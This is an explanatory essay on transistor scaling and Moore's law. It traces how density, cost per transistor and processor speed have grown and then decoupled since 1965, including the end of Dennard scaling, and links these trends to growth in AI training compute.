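# Transistor scaling, technological progress and the growth of AI capability

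## What transistor scaling is and what decoupling means

Transistor scaling is the practice of making transistors smaller so that more of them fit on a given area of a chip. Chip makers have done this for about sixty years at a fairly regular pace, usually called Moore's law. The term has also become shorthand for progress in computing, in artificial intelligence (AI) and sometimes in technology as a whole. This shorthand works only while the things it groups together grow in step. Two quantities have decoupled when they used to grow together but growth in one no longer predicts growth in the other.

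### Transistors, chips and density

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the standard design, described in Richard Jones's *Moore's Law, past and future*, a silicon channel has a contact at each end and a thin layer of insulating oxide on top, with a metal electrode called the gate over the oxide. Voltage on the gate controls the current through the channel. On and off represent one and zero, and circuits of these switches store data and do arithmetic. The size of the current hardly matters, as long as the next switch responds differently to on and off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, compares this to a pile of sand, which is still a pile after half the grains are removed and can be halved repeatedly until a single grain is left.

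A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries a complete circuit, including the wiring. In a process similar to printing, manufacturers project patterns of light onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and use gases to deposit or etch away material in those patterns. They then cut the wafer into separate chips. Some chips have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Brooks points out that making a circuit takes the same time however many components it holds, so packing in more of them is worthwhile as long as the yield stays good.

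Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Transistor count is density multiplied by the chip's area, so it can rise without any gain in density. Intel's 8080 processor covered 20 square millimetres in 1975 and Apple's M1 Max covers 425, according to the essay *Moore on Moore*. At the same density, the newer chip would hold about 21 times as many transistors. To double density, engineers have to cut each component's length and width to 71 per cent. Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, by a length in nanometres, but the name long ago stopped matching any dimension on the chip. On a "5 nm" chip, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart.

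### What Moore predicted, and where 18 months came from

Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a trade magazine article about cost. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past some point, though, the yield drops so far that adding more raises the cost per component. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit. He wrote that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why it should not keep doing so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975.

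Moore's forecast was loose. The Computer History Museum's *1965* page recounts that he drew his line through five points. His numbers also do not quite agree with each other, since 50 doubled ten times makes 51,200, as Tom Halfhill calculated in Microprocessor Report (2004). Moore counted resistors and diodes as well as transistors. He did not forecast computer speed, although he did remark that smaller dimensions let a circuit run faster at the same power per unit area. Dennard scaling states that idea precisely. When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it switches faster while power per unit area stays constant.

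In a 1975 speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore predicted that the rate would slow to a doubling every two years "by the end of the decade". He based this on the sources of past growth. Between 1959 and 1975, the component count of the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, largely the removal of wasted space between components. By 1975 little wasted space was left, and he doubted that cleverness could contribute more than another factor of four.

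In his breakdown, as in any growth with several causes, the factors multiply (20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000), so their logarithms add. The base-2 logarithm of a factor is its number of doublings. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, 32 is 5 and 100 is 6.6, which makes about 16 doublings in 16 years. Cleverness therefore supplied about 40 per cent of the doublings. Without it, 9.3 remain, or one every 21 months, which is not far from the two years that Moore announced.

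Two years became the commonly cited doubling period, though sources differ on what doubles. Intel's *Press Kit* says the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, says transistor density doubles every two years, with a matching fall in the cost of each transistor.

The popular figure of 18 months refers to processor performance. Dave House, a former Intel manager, explained its origin at a 2005 anniversary event that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed. He said that a doubling of transistors every two years was not much use in selling processors, but it allowed performance to double about every 18 months, and Intel promoted that number. People then repeated it as a statement about transistor counts. Moore, on the same stage, agreed, and in a remark that *Moore on Moore* reproduces, he explained that the count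 doubled every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. "I never said 18 months," he told the Los Angeles Times for *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015). Halfhill had earlier offered a rival account, in which people took the midpoint between 12 and 24 months. House's account is better because he was there and it explains why the figure refers to performance.

By then the confusion had spread well beyond Intel's customers. Mollick (2006) quotes a business journal that defined Moore's law as chip performance doubling every eighteen months. The confusion also reached AI forecasting. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) compared the 300,000-fold growth since 2012 in the computation used for the largest AI training runs with the growth Moore's law would have produced over the same period. The original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI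 results* quotes, assumed a doubling every 18 months and gave 12-fold growth. OpenAI later changed this to two years and 7-fold. The gap is much larger over longer periods. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Halfhill calculated that a chip would have 37 million components in 2004 if the number doubled every 24 months, and 3.3 billion if it doubled every 18.

### The chain from density to economic output

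Several quantities, each with its own unit, connect smaller transistors to a larger economy. Denser chips give designers more transistors and, while Dennard scaling held, also gave them faster ones. Both raise computing performance, the work a processor does per second. Engineers measure it with a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, or by counting operations. In AI the usual operation is the FLOP, one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Price-performance is computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware, so it can improve when prices fall even if speed stays the same.

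AI developers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which are designed for multiplying large tables of numbers. These chips and general-purpose processors both benefit from gains in transistor density but use them differently, so AI chips do not get their speed from faster general-purpose processors.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. It equals the number of chips, times the FLOP/s each chip actually achieves, times the length of the training run. A developer can therefore increase it without better chips, by buying more chips or running them longer.

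Capability is what an AI system can do. Scaling laws are empirical relationships between how well a model does and its inputs, which are training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and compute. The usual yardstick is the loss, which Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains as a measure of how far the model's predictions miss. Other yardsticks are test scores and the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and this reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer triples its training compute while better algorithms halve the compute needed, effective compute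 rises sixfold.

Economic output comes last, and it depends on how many firms use the systems and what else they have to change to do so. Some influence also runs the other way. *Moore on Moore* describes a cycle in which better chips enlarge the market, and the larger market pays for the research and factories for the next generation. Two quantities that rise together may each be contributing to the other's growth, so the chain is a simplification. It is still useful because one can ask at every link how much of the growth on one side passes to the other.

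### Growth rates and the two forms of decoupling

Answering that requires expressing growth on both sides as an annual rate. A doubling time of T years corresponds to annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1, so a two-year doubling time gives √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent a year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
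| 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10-fold |
| 5 years | 15% | 4-fold |

The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Jones treats growth of 50 per cent a year as a doubling every two years, but at that rate a quantity doubles in 1.7 years. Over two decades, it grows roughly 3,300-fold, compared with roughly 1,000-fold if it doubles every two years.

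For any link in the chain, growth on the far side splits into two parts:

**growth of output = elasticity × growth of input + growth from other sources**

Elasticity is the percentage change in output when the input rises by one per cent. The formula follows from assuming that output equals A × input^e, where e is the elasticity and A stands for everything else that affects output. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the formula gives the change in that sum over a year. It is exact for growth measured in doublings (or any other logarithmic unit) and nearly right for small percentages. With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer has to quadruple the input to double the output.

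House's figures fit the formula with more than one elasticity. Transistor counts grew by 0.5 doublings a year and performance by 0.67. If the elasticity was 1, other sources such as faster switching added 0.17 doublings, or about 12 per cent, a year. But an elasticity of 1.33 with nothing from other sources fits just as well, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is right while both series grow steadily. The years in which a trend broke are therefore the most informative, because the two explanations predict different results when growth in the transistor count changes pace. If that growth fell to 0.25 doublings a year, performance would grow by 0.42 doublings under the first explanation and 0.33 under the second.

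Decoupling can happen in two ways. The output may keep growing after the input slows, because other sources compensate. Jones interprets the recent growth of computing power this way, with software, specialised chips and better packaging contributing more as miniaturisation contributes less. Or the input may keep growing while the output does not, because the elasticity has fallen or another source of growth has stopped contributing. The standard example is processor speed in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling ended and transistor counts kept rising without the earlier gains in speed.

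When other sources of improvement have taken over, a slowdown in transistor scaling is poor evidence that computing is about to slow. Continued scaling is also poor evidence that computing will speed up if the output has already stalled. But an output that keeps growing through a slowdown may still depend on transistor scaling as an input. If the elasticity has not changed, the output would have grown faster had the input kept its pace, and the other sources may not last.

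Elasticities multiply along a chain. If, for illustration, each of the five links from density to economic output had an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more density would add about 0.03 per cent to economic output. Strong growth in output would then have to come almost entirely from other factors that enter at later links.

### Why technological progress has no single measure

People also use Moore's law for a much broader claim, that technology in general advances exponentially. Jones objects that "technology isn't a single thing that improves at a given rate", since at any moment some technologies are accelerating, others are stagnating and a few may be going backwards. Averaging them would require deciding how much a better battery counts relative to a better vaccine, and there is no natural unit for that. When someone asked Moore in 2005 whether his law also held for genetics, robotics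 and nanotechnology, he declined to comment because "I haven't made the plots myself", according to the transcript in Microprocessor Report.

Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) as a substitute. TFP growth is the output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates US TFP by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined labour and capital. Its *Total factor productivity, 2025* reports that in the private nonfarm business sector in 2025, output grew by 2.6 per cent, combined inputs by 1.7 per cent and TFP by 0.8 per cent (the figures do not add up exactly because of rounding). This calculation is the decoupling formula with an elasticity of 1, and TFP growth is the "other sources" term. At 0.8 per cent a year, TFP would take 87 years to double.

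Because TFP is a residual, it captures more than technology. According to the notes to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, it also reflects efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. In the same series, TFP rose by 3.9 per cent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 per cent in 2022, but American technology is unlikely to have improved so sharply in one year and then got worse the next.

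Computing performance, capability and TFP can therefore change by different amounts after the same event. Suppose a chip maker doubles the FLOP/s of its main AI chip and keeps the price the same. Computing performance and price-performance have both doubled. When a developer trains a model with twice the compute, the loss may fall a little, the time horizon may lengthen noticeably and a test score already near 100 per cent may barely move. TFP may not change for years. It rises only when firms get more output from the same labour and capital, and a firm that fills a building with the new chips has at first only added to its capital.

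## Transistor density and the cost of a transistor since 1965

Moore's 1965 article was about the cost of a component, but people usually state his law as a count of transistors. For decades the difference hardly mattered, because each new process node made transistors both denser and cheaper. Since about 2012, increases in density have no longer brought matching reductions in cost, and density now grows far more slowly than the two-year doubling that people still quote.

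### Density by period

According to *Measuring Moore's Law*, by the economist Flamm (2018), a traditional process node cut by 30 per cent the smallest dimension that a factory could reliably print, which was enough to double density. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years. Makers of DRAM, the main memory of a computer, beat that pace by quadrupling the number of bits on a chip every three years, partly by redesigning the memory cell. The number of components on a DRAM chip therefore did double every 18 months, although House's figure for Intel's processors referred to performance.

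Planning partly explains the faster schedule that followed. In the early 1990s Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, sponsored a roadmap so that the technologies each node requires would be ready at the same time. From the mid-1990s, new nodes arrived every two years until the 14 nm node in 2014. Intel then expected its next node, 10 nm, to take about four years.

Density on real chips did not double at every node. From figures that Intel showed its investors in 2015, Flamm calculated that the average area per transistor shrank by 38 per cent at each node between 130 nm in 2002 and 22 nm in 2012. Density therefore grew about 11-fold in ten years, or 27 per cent a year. The main reason it did not double at each node was the increasingly complex wiring between transistors. Flamm was puzzled that the decline was identical at five successive nodes, and he suspects that Intel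 used a long-run trend instead of averages from its chips.

For later years the most useful figures come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC dates volume production of its 7 nm node to 2018, 5 nm to 2020, 3 nm to 2022 and 2 nm to the last quarter of 2025. According to TSMC, 7 nm has three times the density of 16 nm in logic, the circuits that compute, and N3E, a revised version of 3 nm, has about 1.6 times the logic density of 5 nm. N2P, the version of 2 nm that TSMC expects most customers to choose, has a logic density about 20 per cent higher than N3E's. For the years in between, WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022) calculates the size of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in on-chip memory. The chip would cover about 255 square millimetres at 16 nm, 56 at 5 nm and 44 at 3 nm.

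| Period | Basis | Density gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s to mid-1990s | One node every three years, nominal | 2× per node | 26% | 3 years |
| Mid-1990s to 2014 | One node every two years, nominal | 2× per node | 41% | 2 years |
| 2002 to 2012 | Intel, 130 nm to 22 nm | 11× | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 2014 to 2020 | TSMC, 16 nm to 5 nm, WikiChip's hypothetical chip | 4.6× | 29% | 2.7 years |
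| 2020 to end of 2025 | TSMC, 5 nm to 2 nm, logic only | 1.9× | about 13% | about 6 years |
| End of 2025 to 2029 | TSMC, 2 nm to A13, whole chip, planned | 1.3× | 6–8% | 9–12 years |

The clearest break in the trend comes after 5 nm, and the row for 2020 to 2025 overstates progress because whole chips gain less density than their logic does. TSMC's "chip density" figures assume a mix of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM (fast on-chip memory) and 20 per cent analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025). Suppose these are shares of area, logic and SRAM both become 1.2 times denser, and the analog circuits stay the same size. The chip then needs 0.8/1.2 + 0.2 = 0.87 of its former area, which makes it 1.15 times as dense. TSMC claims the same 1.15 for N2P over N3E. Spread over the three years between 3 nm and 2 nm, this gain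 is about 5 per cent a year.

The next nodes continue at roughly this pace. A16, a version of 2 nm for large computing chips, offers up to 1.10 times the chip density of N2P. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that TSMC now expects volume production of A16 in 2027 instead of 2026. TSMC plans to follow it in 2028 with A14, about 20 per cent denser than 2 nm. A13, which TSMC (2026) has scheduled for 2029, saves another 6 per cent of area.

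Intel claims somewhat larger density gains. Its current node, 18A, has 1.3 times the chip density of its predecessor, Intel 3, according to Intel (2026). An improved version, 18A-P, uses 18 per cent less power at the same performance but is no denser. It was in risk production (early manufacturing ahead of full volume) by June, according to Intel (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 14A performance and new 'Turbo Cells'* (2025) reports another 1.3-fold increase in density for the next node, 14A. Intel expects to produce 14A in high volume in 2028, according to Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (2026). If 18A counts from 2025, density would grow by about 9 per cent a year between the two nodes. All these multiples are the manufacturers' own claims, and each compares a node with an earlier one from the same company, so they show how fast each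 company is progressing but can't be used to tell which is ahead.

### Why node names mislead

If node names were lengths, density would rise with the square of their ratio. It would increase 5.2 times from 16 nm to 7 nm, 2.8 times from 5 nm to 3 nm, and 2.25 times from 3 nm to 2 nm. TSMC's figures for logic density over the same steps are 3, 1.6 and 1.2 times. Forecasts based on node names will therefore overstate progress at every step, and by more at the recent ones.

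The name of Intel's 18A process stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres, but has little to do with any dimension. Neighbouring gates are 50 nanometres apart, the same as in Intel 3, and the lowest layer of wires has a spacing of 32 nanometres, slightly wider than the earlier 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. Intel instead increased density by moving the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which left more room for signal wires on the front and made blocks of circuitry 6 to 11 per cent smaller, and by adopting a new transistor in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon ribbons.

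The attention to wiring is typical of recent nodes. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* explains that wires have become harder to shrink than transistors. Chips with more transistors also need more layers of wiring, and each layer adds to manufacturing costs.

### More transistors without more density

A chip maker can also add transistors by using more silicon. The size of a single die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is limited by the reticle field, the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Designers can exceed this limit by connecting several dies inside one package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the size of the reticle field. It plans a version 14 times the size of the field for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory.

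Package area would then grow 2.5-fold in about two years, while TSMC's new node for 2028 adds about 20 per cent to density. The number of transistors per package would therefore grow faster than Moore's law predicts. In *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, James treats multi-die packages and vertically stacked transistors as the start of a third era of scaling. In the first era, smaller transistors were automatically better, and in the second, new materials and transistor shapes kept the shrinking going. Unlike shrinking transistors, which saves silicon, enlarging the package uses more of it, and the customer pays for every extra die.

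### Logic, SRAM and DRAM

SRAM began shrinking more slowly than logic well before logic slowed to its present pace. WikiChip reported in 2022 that TSMC's densest SRAM cell, which stores one bit, measured 0.021 square micrometres at both 5 nm and N3E, a later version of the 3 nm process. In the original 3 nm process, the cell measured 0.0199 square micrometres, 5 per cent smaller than at 5 nm. In WikiChip's hypothetical chip, which has the same number of memory cells at every node, SRAM takes up 17.6 per cent of the area at 16 nm, 22.5 per cent at 5 nm and nearly 30 per cent at 3 nm.

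SRAM cells are hard to shrink because the strengths of their transistors have to be in the right proportion. A standard cell has six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. If the loop is too weak, reading the bit can flip it, and if it is too strong, writing fails. Tiny transistors vary more from one to the next because a difference of a few atoms matters more. Fudzilla names this variability as a common limit on shrinking memory cells without making them unstable. In a logic gate, a weak transistor usually just makes the gate slower, but in an SRAM cell it can destroy the data. A large chip has hundreds of millions of these cells, so even very rare failures matter.

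In the transistors of the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, current flows through upright fins of silicon, and each transistor has a whole number of fins. Logic designers could also shrink their circuits by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor and could not shrink this way.

Ribbon transistors relaxed this constraint because designers can vary a ribbon's width, and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) calls the change a boon for SRAM. TSMC's *Logic* page gives a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre for the 2 nm node, compared with about 32 at N3E. Density has still grown by only about 3 per cent a year since 2020. The cell itself may not have shrunk. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives its area as about 0.0175 square micrometres, but IEEE Spectrum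 gives 0.021 for the densest blocks from both TSMC and Intel. If IEEE Spectrum is right, TSMC increased density by shrinking the supporting circuits around the cells.

DRAM faces a different obstacle, because each cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, and a capacitor that is too small holds too little charge to read reliably. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers have therefore used three-dimensional capacitors, which take up less of the chip's surface. Flamm reports that by the mid-2010s Micron, an American memory maker, was regularly telling investors that scaling limits were slowing its growth. For flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, Micron planned no shrinking beyond 16 nm and stacked the cells vertically instead.

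### The research effort behind each doubling

Even while the doubling lasted, sustaining it took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated the number of "effective" researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. For output they used growth in the number of transistors on a processor, which they put at a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. This is the logarithmic rate for doubling every two years (ln 2 ÷ 2 = 0.35). The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity, defined as growth divided by researchers, fell 18-fold. That is a fall of roughly 7 per cent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

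In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that this result depends on what counts as an idea. Productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. The same exponential curve fits both definitions. Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and his co-authors use percentage growth for transistors and crop yields but years of life gained for medicine. They see this as choosing a definition to match the historical trend, so that only the number of researchers can change measured productivity.

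Because of this objection, semiconductors can't support a general claim that ideas are running out. Bloom has said it is "pretty obvious that individual areas are going to slow down", and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear. But the 18-fold rise in research effort doesn't depend on which definition is used, and it is the part that matters for Moore's law, which is a claim about percentage growth. A separate weakness is that not all of this research was aimed at density. Intel's development work on 18A-P, for example, reduced power use without adding transistors. Density has also grown more slowly since 2020, so unless the industry has cut its research, productivity measured by percentage growth has fallen further.

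### Why transistors used to get cheaper

Flamm breaks the manufacturing cost of a transistor into two factors:

**cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor**

Each traditional node halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly over the long run, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, which are cheaper to process per square centimetre. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with every node. One node every three years gives a fall of 21 per cent a year (0.5^(1/3) = 0.79), and one every two years gives almost 30 per cent (0.5^(1/2) = 0.71). Flamm's range of 20 to 30 per cent comes from these two rates. He treats it as a minimum for the fall in quality-adjusted prices in competitive markets, since better circuit design and faster switching added further gains.

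After the 130 nm node, Intel's area per transistor kept falling, but by less than half at most nodes. Processing costs rose, and no new wafer size brought them back down. The industry adopted 300-millimetre wafers around 2002 and expected 450-millimetre wafers at the 22 nm node, but never adopted them. By Intel's index, processing a given area cost 2.5 times as much at 14 nm as at 130 nm.

### Evidence of a slowdown, and Intel's dissent

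Around 2012, at the 20 and 22 nm nodes, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay foundries to make them, complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation for graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising.

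Price declines also slowed. The memory price indexes that Flamm collected fell by 27 to 38 per cent a year between 2005 and 2011. Over the next five years, their annual changes ranged from a 14 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The quality-adjusted price of foundry wafers fell by 16 per cent in 2005 and 8 per cent in 2010. The official US index for microprocessors fell by about 50 per cent a year in the late 1990s but only 3 per cent a year from 2011 to early 2015. However, prices include profit, and Intel began a determined effort to raise its margins around 2010, so the microprocessor index probably exaggerates how much the decline in costs slowed.

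Intel disputed that there was a slowdown, but it gave investors two incompatible histories. Flamm read both off the company's slides:

| Node and introduction date | Annual fall in cost per transistor, 2012 slide | Annual fall, 2015 slide |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | 32% | 12% |
| 65 nm (2006) | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nm (2007) | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm (2010) | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm (2012) | 18% | 13% |
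| 14 nm (2014) | – | 19% |

The 2012 slide shows progress slowing sharply after 45 nm. The 2015 slide shows slower progress throughout and then an acceleration. Flamm thinks the likely explanation is that Intel had stopped dividing the area of real chips by their transistor count and switched to a theoretical density that ignores the extra space needed for wiring. The 2015 slide also projected a further 41 per cent fall in cost at 10 nm. Because that node was delayed to late 2018 at the earliest, even the full saving would have been only about 12 per cent a year.

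Intel's costs may still have fallen faster than its customers' and rivals' because of its volume. A manufacturer prints a chip's patterns using a set of masks, which cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. A 14 nm set adds $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer if it is used for 5,000 wafers, and $20,000 to $36,000 if it is used for only 500. The higher range is at least twice Flamm's estimate of $6,225 to $9,960 for processing the wafer itself. Intel was selling perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year and could easily absorb the cost of masks. For a firm making few chips, an older node was often cheaper, and factories using 200-millimetre wafers were expanding again when Flamm wrote.

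Byrne, Oliner and Sichel offered separate evidence against a slowdown. They found that quality-adjusted prices of Intel processors fell by about 40 per cent a year from 2008 to 2012, as fast as from 2000 to 2008. They used only newly introduced chips, arguing that after 2006 Intel kept its list prices unchanged and discounted older models case by case. Flamm tested this with 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 processors and found that the relationship between retail and list prices did not change in 2006. His test cannot rule out private discounts to large computer makers, but it removes the main reason for ignoring the older chips. Prices adjusted for processor performance are still only indirect evidence of what a transistor costs to make.

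### Wafer prices up to 2026

Costs have kept rising at the newest nodes. At 3 nm, TSMC had to print some layers in several exposures with extreme ultraviolet light, which made manufacturing more expensive. James explains in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that N3E returned to a single exposure for some of these layers, but gave up some density to do so. TSMC was thus choosing between denser and cheaper transistors, whereas earlier nodes had provided both.

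TSMC does not comment on its prices, so recent figures come from industry reports. The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* cites a Nikkei Asia report, based on unnamed sources, that base prices will rise by 5 to 10 per cent at the start of that year. Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reports that orders beyond a customer's original forecast could cost another 10 to 15 per cent. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) puts the possible rise in foundry prices higher, at up to 20 per cent. The reported increases extend to nodes as old as 28 nm, where density is fixed, so any increase directly raises the price of a transistor. Memory prices have risen more, with suppliers quintupling them since 2025, according to Sims. That rise reflects a shortage caused by demand for AI, so it is weak evidence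 of what a bit costs to make.

Slow density growth limits how much cheaper transistors can get. If a 2 nm wafer cost the same as a 3 nm one, the 15 per cent gain in chip density would make each transistor 13 per cent cheaper after about three years of development. If the wafer costs over 15 per cent more, each transistor costs more than before. For the cost of a transistor to fall by 20 per cent a year, the low end of Flamm's range, the wafer would have had to become about 40 per cent cheaper. TSMC's plans up to 2029 add 6 to 8 per cent to density each year, so a 10 per cent rise in wafer prices would cancel more than a year of progress. Density is still growing at roughly a fifth of the rate that Moore's law implies, but the price of a transistor at the leading edge may no longer be falling.

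## From smaller transistors to faster processors

For decades smaller transistors were also faster, so each new process node made processors faster as well as cheaper. This gain in speed largely stopped around 2004, although transistor density kept growing at nearly the same rate until about 2020. This is the clearest case in the chain from transistor scaling to AI capability of one step continuing to improve after the next had largely stopped.

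### How Dennard scaling worked

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock frequency is the number of steps, or cycles, per second. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) reports that Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor, ran at 740 kilohertz and executed 92,000 instructions a second. That is about one instruction every eight cycles. Designers made later processors faster by raising the clock frequency and by increasing the number of instructions executed per cycle. By 2004 clocks had reached about 3 gigahertz, some 4,000 times the frequency of the 4004.

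A clock cannot run faster than the transistors can switch. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens to switching speed and power when a transistor shrinks. In their scheme, the engineer divides every dimension by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, and divides the voltage by k as well. The engineer also adds k times as many dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The electric field (volts per unit of distance) then stays the same, so charge moves at its old speed through a shorter channel. The rest follows step by step:

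- Capacitance, the charge that the gate stores per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- Current also falls by k.
- Delay is the time the current needs to move the stored charge, or CV/I. This gives (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the transistor switches k times as fast and the clock frequency can rise by k.
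- Power per transistor is P = CV²f, the energy of one switching cycle times the number of cycles per second. This gives 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k².
- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so power per unit area does not change.

One traditional node corresponds to k = 1.4. Each transistor then switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power, and 1.96 times as many fit in the same area, so the chip can perform 1.96 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 times as many switching operations per second without getting hotter.

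Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with a much larger step, k = 5, by building transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. The current curves of the two devices nearly coincided once voltage and current were rescaled fivefold, although the paper attributes the closeness of the match partly to luck. The wires between transistors did not scale as well. A wire's resistance rises by a factor of k as it shrinks, which cancels the fall in its capacitance, so signals take as long as before to travel along it.

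### What chip makers did in practice

The industry never followed these rules strictly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) plots the voltage of microprocessors from the mid-1980s and shows that it stayed at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s. Manufacturers could keep the voltage that high because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws a large current only while switching, and the switch had cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. Voltage fell in step with transistor size only from the 0.5-micrometre generation, so Dennard scaling in the full sense lasted about ten years.

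Even in those ten years processors got hotter. Designers roughly doubled the clock frequency with each generation, although faster transistors accounted for only a factor of 1.4. Much of the rest came from deeper pipelines, which split each instruction into more and shorter steps so that less has to happen in each cycle. Over the whole period that Horowitz and colleagues studied, power per unit area rose 30-fold. By raising clock frequency faster than transistor scaling could support, designers were bringing processors closer to the limit on how much heat they could give off.

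### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but some current still leaks through below it. This leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. When a transistor is off, its gate is at zero volts, so lowering the threshold narrows the gap between the two and lets more current leak.

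In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, raising the threshold voltage by 160 millivolts cuts leakage 100-fold, which implies that every 80 millivolts changes leakage by a factor of ten. Dennard scaling with k = 1.4 would lower a threshold of 0.40 volts to 0.29, and each transistor would leak about 27 times as much. The next generation would lower the threshold to 0.20 volts and multiply leakage by about ten again.

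Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. They could not lower the supply voltage much further either, because a transistor slows down as the supply gets closer to its threshold. Some leakage is an acceptable trade for speed, and the best compromise is leakage power of about 30 per cent of switching power. From the 130 nm node onwards, supply voltage fell slowly or not at all, and in high-performance processors the slowdown began one node earlier. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, voltage stopped falling near 1 volt. The gate insulator was also nearing its minimum thickness, because current leaks straight through a layer less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers replaced it with materials such as hafnium oxide, which allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but voltage did not return to its earlier rate of decline.

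The effect on heat is easiest to see by repeating the worked generation with the voltage held fixed:

| After one generation with k = 1.4 | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.71× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Voltage | 0.71× | 1× | 1× |
| Clock frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.51× | 1× | 0.71× |
| Transistors per unit area | 1.96× | 1.96× | 1.96× |
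| Power per unit area | 1× | 1.96× | 1.4× |

If designers keep raising the clock frequency by a factor of 1.4 each generation, power per unit area almost doubles each time and is 7.5 times as high after three generations. Even with the clock unchanged, it rises by 40 per cent per generation. To keep the heat constant, designers have to slow the clock to 71 per cent of its former frequency or leave about 29 per cent of the transistors idle at any moment.

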